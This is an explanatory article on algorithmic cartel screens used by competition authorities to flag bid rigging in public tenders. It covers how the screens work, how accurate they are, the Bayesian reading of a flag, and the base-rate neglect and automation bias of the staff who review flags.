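# Cognitive biases in how competition authority staff review algorithmic cartel flags

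## How cartel screening works and who reviews its flags

A cartel is a secret agreement between firms that should be competing to fix prices, divide up customers or decide in advance who will win a contract. Competition authorities, the public bodies that enforce the law against cartels, increasingly use software to search for them. A cartel screen is a statistical or machine-learning test for patterns in market data that fit collusion better than competition. It flags a tender, a firm or a whole market as suspicious. Because a flag does not prove collusion, a reviewer on the authority's staff must decide whether to drop it, check it further or open an investigation.

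Psychologists have described several biases that could affect how officials review a flag. People may give an automated output more weight than its reliability justifies (automation bias), stay too close to the first number they saw (anchoring), or seek and read evidence in ways that favour what they already believe (confirmation bias). How strongly these biases affect competition officials is unknown. Nobody appears to have tested this experimentally, and existing measurements come from other officials and from medicine. Whether those measurements apply to competition officials depends a good deal on what a flag consists of and who reviews it.

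### Why authorities search on their own initiative

The road builders of Ticino, a canton in southern Switzerland, ran a cartel that left unusually full records. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) reconstructs how it worked. From January 1999 to March 2005, the firms met every week under a written agreement of thirteen articles. They announced all new public tenders and the larger private contracts, then chose a winner for each, mainly based on who had the least work in hand and who was nearest to the site. The others submitted cover bids, which were priced high enough to lose. A firm that broke the agreement risked losing its supply of asphalt, which cartel members controlled. The study puts the resulting overcharge at 45% or more.

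In a bid-rigging cartel, the public buyer sees only sealed offers with a plausible winner, so authorities have relied heavily on confessions. Under a leniency programme, a cartel member that reports the cartel escapes some or all of the penalty. But leniency applications fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020, and by 71% in Europe, according to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), a background note for competition officials. The OECD does not think cartels have become rarer, though the count it cites, a record 75 newly uncovered international cartels a year, covers 2010 to 2016 and so mostly predates the fall.

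An authority can also open an investigation on its own initiative (ex officio), without a complaint or a confession. These investigations support leniency programs, since a firm has little reason to confess if it doesn't expect to be caught. Imhof and his co-authors cite studies that estimate an authority's chance of detecting and convicting a cartel at around 10 to 20% a year.

Cartel screens can be structural or behavioural. A structural screen picks out markets where a cartel could form and last, such as those with few sellers, high barriers to entry, a uniform product and frequent dealings between the same firms. A behavioural screen examines what firms did, especially their prices and bids, for signs that a cartel already exists. Imhof and colleagues apply a structural checklist to Ticino and find that nine of its eleven factors point towards collusion. Yet most of those factors were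 just as present in April 2005, when the cartel had collapsed and the same firms were bidding against one another. An authority can therefore use a structural screen to decide which markets to examine, but it needs evidence from firms' behaviour to suspect particular firms.

Most behavioural screening concerns public tenders, because that is where data are available. In 2016, 15 of 27 authorities surveyed by the International Competition Network were doing some screening, according to the OECD. A more recent survey, *Computational Antitrust*, draws on reports from 25 agencies to a Stanford University project. All 25 already use AI, though agencies that contribute to such a project may be more likely to do so, and bid rigging is the most common specific target. The survey also raises the concern that agencies will gradually favour the offences their software can detect.

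### From bids to a flag

*Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels* (Huber and Imhof, 2019) describes a screen built from Swiss road-construction tenders. The screen is a good example to examine because every step is public and needs only the official record of the bids.

If four firms bid 100, 106, 107 and 108 thousand francs to resurface a road, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean) is 3.4%. The two lowest bids are 6 thousand francs apart, while the average gap between neighbouring bids is about 2.7 thousand. Dividing the first gap by the average gap gives a "normalised distance" of 2.25. If the bids are instead 100, 107, 113 and 120 thousand francs, the coefficient of variation rises to 7.7% and the normalised distance falls to 1.05.

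These tenders are invented, but their figures are close to the averages in the Swiss data, which were 3.4% and 2.2 while the cartels were running and 8.1% and 1.0 afterwards. Firms that know the designated winner's price place their cover bids a safe distance above it and close to one another, so the overall spread of bids is small but there is a clear gap between the winning bid and the rest.

No single statistic about the bids in a tender is enough to show whether the bidders colluded. Huber and Imhof computed ten such statistics for each of 584 tenders, 299 from periods when one of four known cartels was active and 285 from the competitive periods that followed. They then trained two models on three quarters of the tenders and tested them on the rest, repeating this over 100 random splits. One model was a lasso regression, which shrinks the weight of uninformative predictors towards zero.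 The other was an ensemble, a weighted average of decision-tree methods and neural networks. Both models give each new tender a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of collusion.

A threshold turns the score into a flag. At the default of 0.5, the lasso wrongly flagged 18% of the competitive tenders and missed 14% of the rigged ones. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cut the false flags to roughly 10% but increased the share of rigged tenders missed to about 30%. At 0.8, that share was 40 to 45%. Huber and Imhof recommend a value between 0.5 and 0.7 for data like theirs. Choosing the threshold is a human judgement, made before any reviewer sees a case, and it determines the mix of errors that reviewers will face. A reviewer who does not know the threshold cannot tell whether a flag marks a strong signal or a marginal one.

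### How accurate the screens are

Both 2019 models classified 84% of tenders correctly. That figure came from what Huber and Imhof describe as near-ideal laboratory conditions, in which every bidder belonged to the cartel during cartel periods and none did in the other periods. When they reversed 15% of the labels at random, as might happen if an authority's records of past cartels were unreliable, accuracy fell to 73 or 74%.

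Cartels often bid against outsiders, whose honest bids make the cartel's pattern harder to detect. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, found that the 2019 screens classified only 61 to 77% of tenders correctly in such cases, depending on the sample. Computing the statistics for every possible group of three or four bids within a tender, so that some groups contain only cartel members, raised this to 67 to 84%.

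Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) present a newer method in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*. It links tenders into a network if they have nearly the same bidders and are close together in time, then uses each tender's statistics to help score its neighbours. They trained the model on all markets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each market. Across eight markets in Switzerland and the Japanese region of Okinawa, average accuracy was 91% with the best settings they tried and 79% with the weakest. The older approach averaged 76% on the same data. With Brazil, Finland and Sweden added, the new method's average over eleven markets was 84%. In Finland, the model flagged 98 of 310 competitive tenders, nearly a third.

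Because the network model passes information between tenders, the scores of ten flagged tenders involving the same firms are partly one signal repeated. A reviewer could easily overlook this and count them as ten separate pieces of evidence. The same sharing of information may explain why the model wrongly flagged 18 of the 38 competitive tenders in one Swiss market. Imhof and colleagues suspect that rigged tenders from the end of the cartel period influenced the scores of the honest ones that came after.

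How often a screen misses a real cartel depends heavily on the type of test. The Ticino cartel gave contracts to firms with low costs, so its bids tracked costs much as competitive bids would. Econometric tests that look for a mismatch between bids and costs therefore mostly classified it as competitive. Tests based on the spread of the bids detected it more readily. Combining screens helps because one type can catch a cartel that another misses.

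David Imhof, who co-authored all these studies, works at the Swiss Competition Commission. This gives the research good data and a close view of practice, but it also means that the published accuracy figures come largely from people close to a user of the screens. Accuracy over a whole test set also differs from the chance that a particular flag is right, which depends on how common cartels are among the tenders screened.

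### From the flag to a decision

An authority must first decide which flags to pursue. Huber and Imhof suggest basing this decision on the share of flagged tenders in a market over a period. Above 50%, an authority might open an investigation immediately; between 20 and 50%, it should look further before deciding whether to open one. Denmark's authority uses Bid Viewer, which combines statistical indicators, machine learning and an analysis of companies' bidding patterns. In the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022), which collects agencies' own summaries, the Danish authority says that flagging is generally only the first step and that the tool should then help staff explore why it flagged a company. This triage draws on data scientists and economists as well as investigators, and authorities differ greatly in how many they have. Canada's digital enforcement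 branch has 55 members, according to *Computational Antitrust*, and Austria's forensics and data unit has four ICT experts.

In the desk review that follows, staff who know the industry examine the flagged tenders. Huber and Imhof propose checking whether the same group of firms keeps turning up, whether the tenders cluster in one region, and whether the suspected firms take turns winning contracts. These checks serve, in their words, to "substantiate the initial suspicion". They do not include a search for innocent explanations. Business at OECD, which represents companies, points out in the same collection that following a rival's price, declining to bid or bidding deliberately high can all be lawful when the firms have no agreement.

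Up to this point, an authority can reverse almost everything it has done. The bid records are official documents, the firms need not know that anyone is reading them, and dropping a mistaken flag does the firms no harm. But if a reviewer drops a correct flag, the cartel continues, and nobody complains because no outsider knew of the flag. An authority will eventually learn of its needless investigations, but it may never learn of the cartels it missed by dropping correct flags.

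Opening an investigation is a formal act of the authority. The Swiss commission may open one when it has reasonable grounds to assume that a cartel exists. Wallimann and colleagues report that in 2013 it opened one into road construction in the See-Gaster region, based essentially on a statistical screen. In 2016 the commission fined eight firms a total of 5 million francs, and four of them appealed.

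Brazil's authority, CADE, has described a longer process. Its screening system, Cérebro ("brain"), dates from 2014. CADE told the OECD that in 2016 it began an investigation based solely on Cérebro's results, though the OECD's background note dates the first such investigation to 2018. CADE had applied two tests, one based on Benford's law, a regularity in how often each leading digit occurs in many kinds of data, and one based on entropy, a measure of disorder. The tests singled out 16 companies that had taken part in 4,400 tenders. Four years later, in 2020, the Federal Police served search warrants at the head offices of 14 companies, and CADE then opened proceedings against 42 companies and 43 individuals. CADE names the institutions that acted but not the officials who judged the original 16 companies suspicious enough to pursue. A reviewer's biases would bear most directly on that judgment.

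A dawn raid, an unannounced inspection to secure evidence, cannot be undone. Until then, the authority's main advantage is that the suspects do not know they are under scrutiny. Huber and Imhof warn that a cartel that learns of the screening may destroy the evidence. A raid that finds nothing permanently alerts the firms, and if they are innocent, it disrupts their business and puts them under suspicion. The authorisation process varies. In Brazil, the police needed warrants. The European Commission ordered its own inspection of tyre makers in 2024, based partly on software screening of their public statements, and a court reviewed the order only afterwards.

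In the final decision, the authority rules on whether the firms broke the law, and the firms can challenge the ruling in court. The screen itself matters little by this stage. The OECD notes that screens seldom provide sufficient proof of a breach, and Italy's authority regards them as circumstantial evidence that rarely supports a finding alone. A flag therefore has most of its influence early on, when a few staff decide, largely out of sight, what to do next.

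### Systems in use

Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, uses a tool called BRAVA (Bid Rigging Algorithm for Vigilance in Antitrust). The CNMC trained it on the Spanish public procurement database to classify bids as potentially collusive or not, and added a map of links between firms, bids and individuals. BRAVA's scores come with explanations from two standard techniques, LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed, so a reviewer can see, for instance, that the narrow spread of the bids drove the result. *Computational Antitrust* cautions that such explanations may be after-the-fact rationalisations, which legal staff cannot meaningfully evaluate. According to *Levelling the playing field?*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the CNMC's president, Cani Fernández, said in February 2026 that the authority had already used BRAVA in cases that ended in sanctions. This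 shows that some of its flags were right, or at least useful, but not how many others the staff had to review.

Cérebro runs more tests than the two in its early case. It combines public and private databases into one searchable store and tests for cover bids, rotating winners, stable market shares and bidders that take part only to lose. It also compares the text of rival offers and the metadata of the files, which may reveal that two supposed competitors worked from the same document. Reviewers can check this evidence, unlike a score, by opening the two files. A narrow spread of bids is harder to verify because honest firms with similar costs can produce one too.

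The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority was less successful with its earlier tool, Screening for Cartels, which it offered to public buyers. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, criticised it in a 2019 article subtitled "Cheating at Solitaire to Sell Fool's Gold?" According to the OECD, decentralised data impaired the tool. A buyer who tests only its own tenders may miss a rotation of winners that runs across a dozen buyers. The authority is now trialling a new AI tool for detecting collusion in bids for public contracts. McCann FitzGerald reports that the pilot was "described as successful", but gives no figures for its errors.

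Russia's Federal Antimonopoly Service (FAS) has published more figures than most authorities. Its state information system, Antikartel, dates from 2025 and uses AI to analyse tender documents for signs of collusion. By 16 October 2026, the FAS had used it to open 12 cases, another 31 investigations were under way, and regional offices were checking 117 further files, according to CNews' *В России ИИ начал искать картельные сговоры при госзакупках* (2026), which cites the office of Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko. The same day, the FAS announced what it called the first case in which the system had found the signs of a cartel by itself, according to Российская газета's *ФАС впервые возбудила дело о картеле с помощью ИИ* (2026). The case concerns two companies that bid to maintain the buildings of children's schools and nurseries near Moscow. The two reports are hard to reconcile unless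 staff already had a suspicion in the other 11 cases and used the system to follow it up.

In November an official of the service's anti-cartel department said that 65% of the cases its central office had opened in 2026 involved the use of Antikartel, according to Life.ru's *ИИ помог ФАС возбудить 65% дел* (2026). This is again ambiguous, because "use" could mean that a flag from the software prompted the case or that an investigator consulted the software later. The difference matters for studying bias because the flag comes before the reviewer forms an opinion in the first case and after it in the second.

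None of these counts shows how many flags were wrong, because the 12 cases, 31 investigations and 117 files are all matters that someone decided to pursue. To show that, the FAS would also have to publish how many tenders the system screened, how many it flagged, how many of those flags staff discarded, and how the opened cases ended. The number of opened cases is also an awkward measure of success. It reflects how often officials agreed with the software strongly enough to act, so it would rise if they accepted flags too readily.

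## How much a flag should change a reviewer's mind

Judging whether officials accept flags too readily requires a standard for how much a flag should change their minds. Probability theory provides a better standard than the outcome of a single case, because even a careful reviewer will sometimes pursue innocent firms. The probability of collusion after a flag depends on how likely collusion was beforehand and on how much more often the screen flags rigged tenders than honest ones. Reviewers rely on the software justifiably when their confidence matches this probability, and they are biased when their confidence is persistently too high or too low.

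### Ten thousand tenders

The numbers in this example are invented, though the error rates are close to those Huber and Imhof found for Swiss road construction. An authority screens 10,000 tenders, of which cartels have rigged 200 (2%). The screen flags 85% of the rigged tenders (170) and misses the other 30. It also wrongly flags 15% of the 9,800 honest tenders (1,470). Reviewers therefore receive 1,640 flags, of which about 10% are correct.

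This screen classifies 85% of tenders correctly, but about 90% of its flags are wrong because competitive tenders outnumber rigged ones by 49 to 1. Accuracy is a poor guide when cartels are rare, since software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on the same tenders.

A flag raises the probability of collusion from 2% to 10%, and the probability falls to 0.4% for the 8,360 tenders without one. A reviewer who expects nine in ten flagged tenders to be innocent is using the screen correctly. If she puts the chance of collusion in a flagged tender at 85%, she has confused the share of rigged tenders that the screen flags with the share of flagged tenders that are rigged. If a run of false alarms leads her to treat a flagged tender like any other, she is giving the flag too little weight.

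Reducing false flags would increase the share of flags that are correct much more than reducing misses would. If the screen wrongly flagged only 5% of honest tenders, it would produce 490 false flags and 170 correct ones, so 26% of its flags would be correct. If it instead caught every rigged tender but still flagged 15% of the honest ones, the share would rise only to 12%.

### The same answer from Bayes' rule

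Bayes' rule gives these results without counting tenders. In its odds form it reads:

odds of collusion after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag points to rigging. It is the share of rigged tenders that the screen flags divided by the share of honest tenders that it flags. In the example, the odds of rigging before the flag are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49, and the likelihood ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 5.7 to 49, which is a probability of 5.7 ÷ (5.7 + 49), or about 10%. If the screen flagged 5% of honest tenders instead, the likelihood ratio would be 17, and the odds of 17 to 49 would give a probability of about 26%.

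The same flag can therefore be much more likely to be right in one place than in another. The table gives the share of correct flags from a screen that catches 85% of rigged tenders.

| Share of tenders that are rigged | If the screen flags 15% of honest tenders | If it flags 5% of honest tenders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 39% | 65% |
| 40% | 79% | 92% |

Researchers usually test screens under conditions like those in the bottom row. In *Public procurement cartels* (2026), Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues trained models on 73 proven cartels from seven European countries. In their test, 1,189 of the 2,942 contracts (40%) were rigged, and 80.5% of the best model's flags were correct. The model wrongly flagged 234 of the 1,753 honest contracts. With the same error rates but a base rate of 2%, only about 11% of its flags would be correct.

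An authority can raise the base rate by screening only suspicious markets. Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues (2023), in *The value of screening tools in cartel cases*, suggest ranking markets by their risk of collusion and regularly screening the riskiest ones. It is uncertain how much this would help, because Harrington and Imhof, in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (2022), suspect that only a small fraction of markets contain a cartel, even among those ideally suited to collusion, with two firms, identical products and stable demand.

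The base rate also depends on the comparison group. One reviewer may compare a tender with all public contracts, while another compares it with asphalt contracts in a region with a history of cartels. They will draw different conclusions from the same flag, and both may be reasoning well. Unless they can agree on the right group, it is hard to show that either is biased.

### When more evidence adds something

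Suppose a reviewer follows up a flag with a second check that comes out positive for 80% of rigged tenders and 20% of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the check is independent of the screen, it will be positive for 136 of the 170 correctly flagged tenders and 294 of the 1,470 wrongly flagged ones. A positive result then raises the probability of collusion from 10% to 136 out of 430, or about 32%. The check is independent if honest tenders with a flag are just as likely to test positive as honest tenders without one, and the same is true of rigged tenders.

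Suppose the screen flagged a tender because the bids were close together. The reviewer opens the file, calculates the spread and finds that it is narrow. Every tender flagged for this reason would give the same result, whether rigged or honest, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. A reviewer who treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 4 will wrongly raise the probability to 32%.

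Screening statistics often overlap. The coefficient of variation, the skewness and the gap between the two lowest bids, for example, are all calculated from the same few bids. Harrington and Imhof point out that this overlap usually doesn't matter for machine learning, since the model only has to predict and can weigh all the statistics together. But a reviewer who adds them up one by one can count the same information more than once.

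Most real checks are only partly independent. Arve and colleagues argue that a second screen greatly reduces false positives, even if the screens are correlated, and that two screens pointing to collusion should be enough to justify a dawn raid. In their simulations, each screen correctly clears 75% of honest tenders, and the correlations between screens range from 0.65 to 0.85. They report that the reduction is statistically significant, but its size matters more. If the correlation between two screens' results is 0.85 among both honest and rigged tenders, and each screen also catches 75% of rigged tenders, one flag has a likelihood ratio of 3. Two independent flags would have a ratio of 9, but two correlated ones have a ratio of only 3.25. At a base rate of 2%, the second flag raises the probability of collusion from 5.8% to 6.2%, whereas an independent one would raise it to 15.5%. The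 second screen removes only about 11% of the false positives, along with about 4% of the true ones, so agreement between two such screens is weak grounds for a raid.

Evidence from outside the bid figures is more promising, such as signs that two rivals prepared their offers in the same document. Cost data are also outside evidence, but they can make a cartel look innocent. Imhof and colleagues showed that the Ticino cartel's bids followed its members' costs, so passing a test of whether bids follow costs would have been weak evidence of innocence.

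The same problem arises when a reviewer looks at many flags in one market. Huber and Imhof's rule of thumb is to look further when a screen flags 20 to 50% of a market's tenders, and to consider an immediate investigation above that. If each honest tender had an independent 15% chance of a false flag, an honest market with 40 tenders would reach 20% about one time in four, but would almost never reach 50%. But false flags often have a common cause. Hermstrüwer and Imhof, who tested models across six jurisdictions, found that Japan's legal limits on the highest and lowest permitted bids compress honest bids until they resemble rigged ones elsewhere. A model trained abroad will raise false alarms throughout such a market, so a hundred flags there may be little more evidence of a cartel than one.

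### Why the true figures are seldom known

An authority will lack most of the inputs it needs to do this calculation for its own flags. The base rate is unknown because, as Harrington and Imhof stress, authorities can't tell from the cartels they discover how many they miss.

The screen's error rates are also uncertain, partly because of selection bias. Models learn from detected cartels, which may not be typical. According to *Outsmarting Pac-Man with Artificial Intelligence* (De Cooman, 2023), more than 90% of the European Commission's cartel investigations began with a leniency application. Cartels whose members confess may well be less stable or less careful than the rest. If so, a screen will catch a smaller share of hidden cartels than its test results suggest. Test results can also make a screen look worse than it is. The chance of detecting a cartel is around 15%, so some tenders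 that researchers label competitive may belong to undiscovered cartels, and a correct flag on one of them will count as a false alarm. These two errors partly offset each other, but nobody knows which is larger.

Fazekas and colleagues labelled every contract that a convicted firm won during its cartel period as rigged, whatever the product, and every contract that the same firm won after the cartel's exposure as honest. Although this is a sensible way to use court records, it means that their measure of false flags excludes firms never convicted of anything, which won most of the 3.3 million contracts the model later scored. When they tested their models on cartels absent from the training data, which is closer to an authority's real task, the models wrongly flagged 35 to 43% of honest contracts. If 2% of contracts were rigged, a screen that wrongly flagged 35% of honest ones would be right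 in fewer than 6% of its flags, even if it caught every rigged contract.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. In the 2018 working paper by Huber and Imhof, the lasso model wrongly flagged 31% of competitive tenders at the default threshold, compared with 18% in the published version, which had 285 competitive tenders instead of 183. If 2% of tenders are rigged, this difference raises the share of flags that are correct from about 6% to 9%.

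A model may also perform differently in a new market. Wallimann, Emmenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Where is the Limit?*, note that only a few studies have examined how well a model transfers to other markets. Imhof and colleagues found that bid rigging shifts the statistics in the same direction in 12 of 13 markets, but that the normal levels vary, even within a country, so a spread that looks suspicious in one market may be ordinary in another. In the tests by Hermstrüwer and Imhof, models trained entirely on foreign data classified nearly 90% of Finnish bids correctly, but did worse than a coin flip on an Ohio school-milk cartel from the 1980s, whose members mostly held back bids and divided up the market.

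Prices may also rise together for innocent reasons, such as an input becoming more expensive or a competitor leaving the market. Harrington and Imhof expect that such causes will usually be easy to find when they produce a large price movement, but someone has to look for them. If firms match each other's prices without communicating, which the OECD notes is lawful in most jurisdictions, the screen has detected real coordination but there is no cartel to prosecute.

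Medical laboratories face similar problems and still know the error rates of their tests. Arve and colleagues suggest that cartels are harder to test for because they vary more than human bodies do and there are too few observations. Authorities also learn little from their own decisions, since they rarely follow up the flags they drop. Suppose reviewers pursue the 100 most convincing of the 1,640 flags and 40 turn out to be right. That 40% reflects the reviewers' selection as well as the screen, and it doesn't show how many of the other 1,540 were right.

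### Base-rate neglect

People often leave the base rate out of such judgements even when they know it. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer. They told some participants that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. The average answers were 55% and 50% respectively. If 50% was right for the group with 30 engineers, the answer for the group with 70 should have been about 84%.

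In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys set a problem that is closer to a cartel flag. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test for it wrongly comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. They asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely a person with a positive result is to have the disease. The answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 gave it. The most common answer, given by 27, was 95%.

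The way screens report results could make this mistake easier. A model's probability score reflects the mix of cases in its training data, and about half of the tenders in Huber and Imhof's study were rigged. If a score is accurate for that mix but only 2% of an authority's tenders are rigged, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 4%, and a score of 0.9 to about 15%. A reviewer who has never been shown the base rate still neglects it by reading 0.9 as a 90% chance of collusion.

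Other experiments suggest that base-rate neglect is less universal than these results imply. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), found that the share of correct solutions rose from 16% to 46% when they replaced percentages with counts of cases. People can also give new evidence too little weight. Ward Edwards described experiments in the 1960s in which people drew chips from a bag and judged which of two mixtures it held. When the sample made one mixture 97% likely, they typically answered 70 to 80%. So it is not obvious that competition officials would overrate their flags. These experiments also used short, artificial problems with all the numbers supplied, whereas a reviewer usually has to guess the base rate and gets little feedback on the guess.

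### What share of correct flags is good enough

A screen can be useful even if 90% of its flags are wrong. De Cooman repeats the economist Rosa Abrantes-Metz's comparison of screens to thyroid ultrasounds, which can find a nodule but cannot show whether it is malignant. Doctors still use ultrasounds to decide whom to biopsy.

Whether a flag justifies the next step depends on the harm from being wrong. Let H be the harm from taking the step against innocent firms and B the net benefit of taking it against a real cartel. The step is worthwhile if the probability of collusion is higher than H ÷ (B + H). Suppose a desk check on a rigged tender does 20 times as much good as a needless check does harm. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, so a flag that is right 10% of the time justifies the check. If a raid on innocent firms does as much harm as a raid on a cartel does good, the threshold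 for a raid is 50%, and the same flag is far too weak to justify one. These ratios are invented too, but the two thresholds would differ under any plausible ratios.

Researchers tend to consider false positives the more serious error. Huber and Imhof suggest that they may seem the worst kind because they can lead to an unjustified investigation. Arve and colleagues add that pursuing them takes staff away from real cartels, while a missed cartel may still come to light later. Both arguments are strong when a false positive leads to a full investigation, but much weaker when it leads only to a desk check, which takes little work and does the firms no harm.

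Large numbers of desk checks do take a lot of staff time. If each takes half a day, the 1,640 flags in the example will occupy one person for nearly four years. If the screen flagged only 5% of honest tenders, there would be 660 flags, including the same 170 rigged tenders, and the work would take about a year and a half. South Korea's authority ran into this problem with BRIAS, a screening system it launched in 2006. According to the OECD, BRIAS gave so many tenders high scores that staff found it difficult to choose cases. The authority used BRIAS to investigate and sanction 16 cases between 2007 and 2021, and 13 of those date from 2018 or later, after it had improved the system.

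Justifying a raid mainly requires better evidence on each case. In the example, one independent check raises the probability from 10% to 32%, and a second of the same strength would raise it to 65%, above the 50% threshold. A reviewer who counted the same narrow spread of bids as two further checks would also arrive at 65%, but the real probability would still be 10%.

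## Automation bias: accepting wrong flags and missing unflagged cartels

Automation bias includes both checking too little because of an automated output and giving that output too much weight. For example, a reviewer might accept a flag without opening the file, or never consider a market because the screen has flagged nothing there. Acting on a wrong output is a commission error, while missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error.

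### Bias, justified trust and complacency

Relying on software is often sensible, and a bad outcome does not prove that the reliance was biased. In the example of 10,000 tenders, the screen left 8,360 unflagged, and cartels had rigged 30 of those. Checking all 8,360 would take one person about 19 years at half a day each. An authority that does not check them will miss the 30 rigged tenders, but its decision is still reasonable. A reviewer is biased if she misses a cartel that she would have noticed without the software, or if she follows a flag when contrary evidence was easy to find.

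De Cooman (2024), in *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway?*, defines automation bias more narrowly, as an irrational tendency to rely on automated decisions even when the operator suspects a malfunction. This definition covers the worst cases but excludes reviewers who suspect nothing because they haven't checked.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. It can last for years without causing an error, until the data feed breaks or the cartels change how they bid. Automation bias shows up in the decision itself. A reviewer can be biased without being complacent if she reads the whole file, finds a good innocent explanation for the bids and still defers to the score.

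### The flight-simulation experiments

To show that an aid causes errors, researchers need to compare people who have it with people who face the same events without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports such a comparison, using a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

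Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to watch a map and four gauges, and press a button at each of 100 events, when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate, so they could check the aid's advice by looking at another part of the display.

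The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 41% of these on average, while students without it missed only 3%. On six other occasions the aid recommended a response that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed 65% of these wrong prompts. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none. The omission figures are the stronger evidence of bias because they have a comparison group. Students without the aid received no prompts, so there is no comparable figure for the 65%.

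Over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 89 correct responses and those without it 84, according to Skitka's NASA report, because the aid helped a good deal on the 88 events it handled correctly. The statement in the 1999 paper's abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it is true of the other 12 events, on which the aid failed. If the aid had failed on about 20 events, and the students had relied on it just as heavily, the benefit would have disappeared.

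The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that its prompts were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of the wrong prompts, so their mistake was checking too little. Telling cartel reviewers how often flags are right may therefore correct their beliefs without changing what they do.

Pilots also made these errors, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Researchers reminded pilots that five other indicators of engine fire were available. During simulated flights, a warning system then falsely announced a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" cues that had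 not been there. If cartel reviewers do the same, a note written after the decision may list supporting evidence that the reviewer did not see.

None of these people was judging cartels. A reviewer may have days and can ask a colleague, which should make her less prone to the bias than a student who had seconds to respond to a gauge. But the student could check a gauge that was always right, and nothing in a tender file is as reliable.

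### Attention, and the evidence on newer AI

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. Complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. This could happen at a competition authority if a reviewer with three open investigations spent her time on those and only glanced at the flags. She would have no reason to look harder until someone found that the screen had been wrong.

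Skitka distinguishes two ways a commission error can arise. People may act without looking for other evidence, or they may notice the evidence and discount it because they trust the machine more. Showing a reviewer the innocent explanations for a flag helps if she never looked for them, but may do little if she has already seen them and trusts the model more.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias, which also affected teams. On this evidence, neither putting an experienced investigator in charge of the flags nor warning her about over-reliance is likely to be enough.

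Most of that research predates modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that automation bias persists with newer tools. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so it is risky to apply any single error rate to a competition authority, including the 41% and 65% from the flight experiment.

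### Why a reviewer might defer

Workload is the most obvious cause. In the example, desk checks on 1,640 flags would take one person nearly four years at half a day each. If she has to finish in a year, she has about an hour per flag, which is enough to read the score and recalculate the spread of the bids. Recalculating the spread adds nothing if the spread caused the flag. She probably can't find out what asphalt cost that month or ask the buyer why two firms declined to bid.

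Another cause is officials' belief that the system is more reliable than they are. De Cooman argues that a flag reaches officials as the first plausible explanation of the bids, and that it seems to come from a superior authority because algorithms have a reputation for being intelligent and fair. Officials may then stop looking, which is known as search satisfaction. The flight experiment gives some support for this cause, because students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate also followed more of its wrong prompts (a correlation of 0.59). But there were only 39 students, and they answered the questionnaire at the end, when some may have been justifying what they had just done.

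The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.66, for students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility. Aviation Today relates this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone, and counts the computer as a member of the group. Social loafing can easily occur at a competition authority, where investigators may assume that the data scientists have already removed weak flags, while the data scientists may assume that the investigators will remove them.

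Making staff formally accountable may not prevent automation bias. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance and found that it made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

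De Cooman also attributes automation bias to the duty to give reasons. The screen only makes a recommendation, and the official decides whether to follow it. But an official who rejects the recommendation has to write a well-reasoned decision, whereas one who follows it can borrow much of its reasoning. Since following takes less work, De Cooman expects officials to follow recommendations more often than they reject them. This hypothesis appears not to have been tested on competition staff. As a remedy, he proposes that an independent official check for over-reliance.

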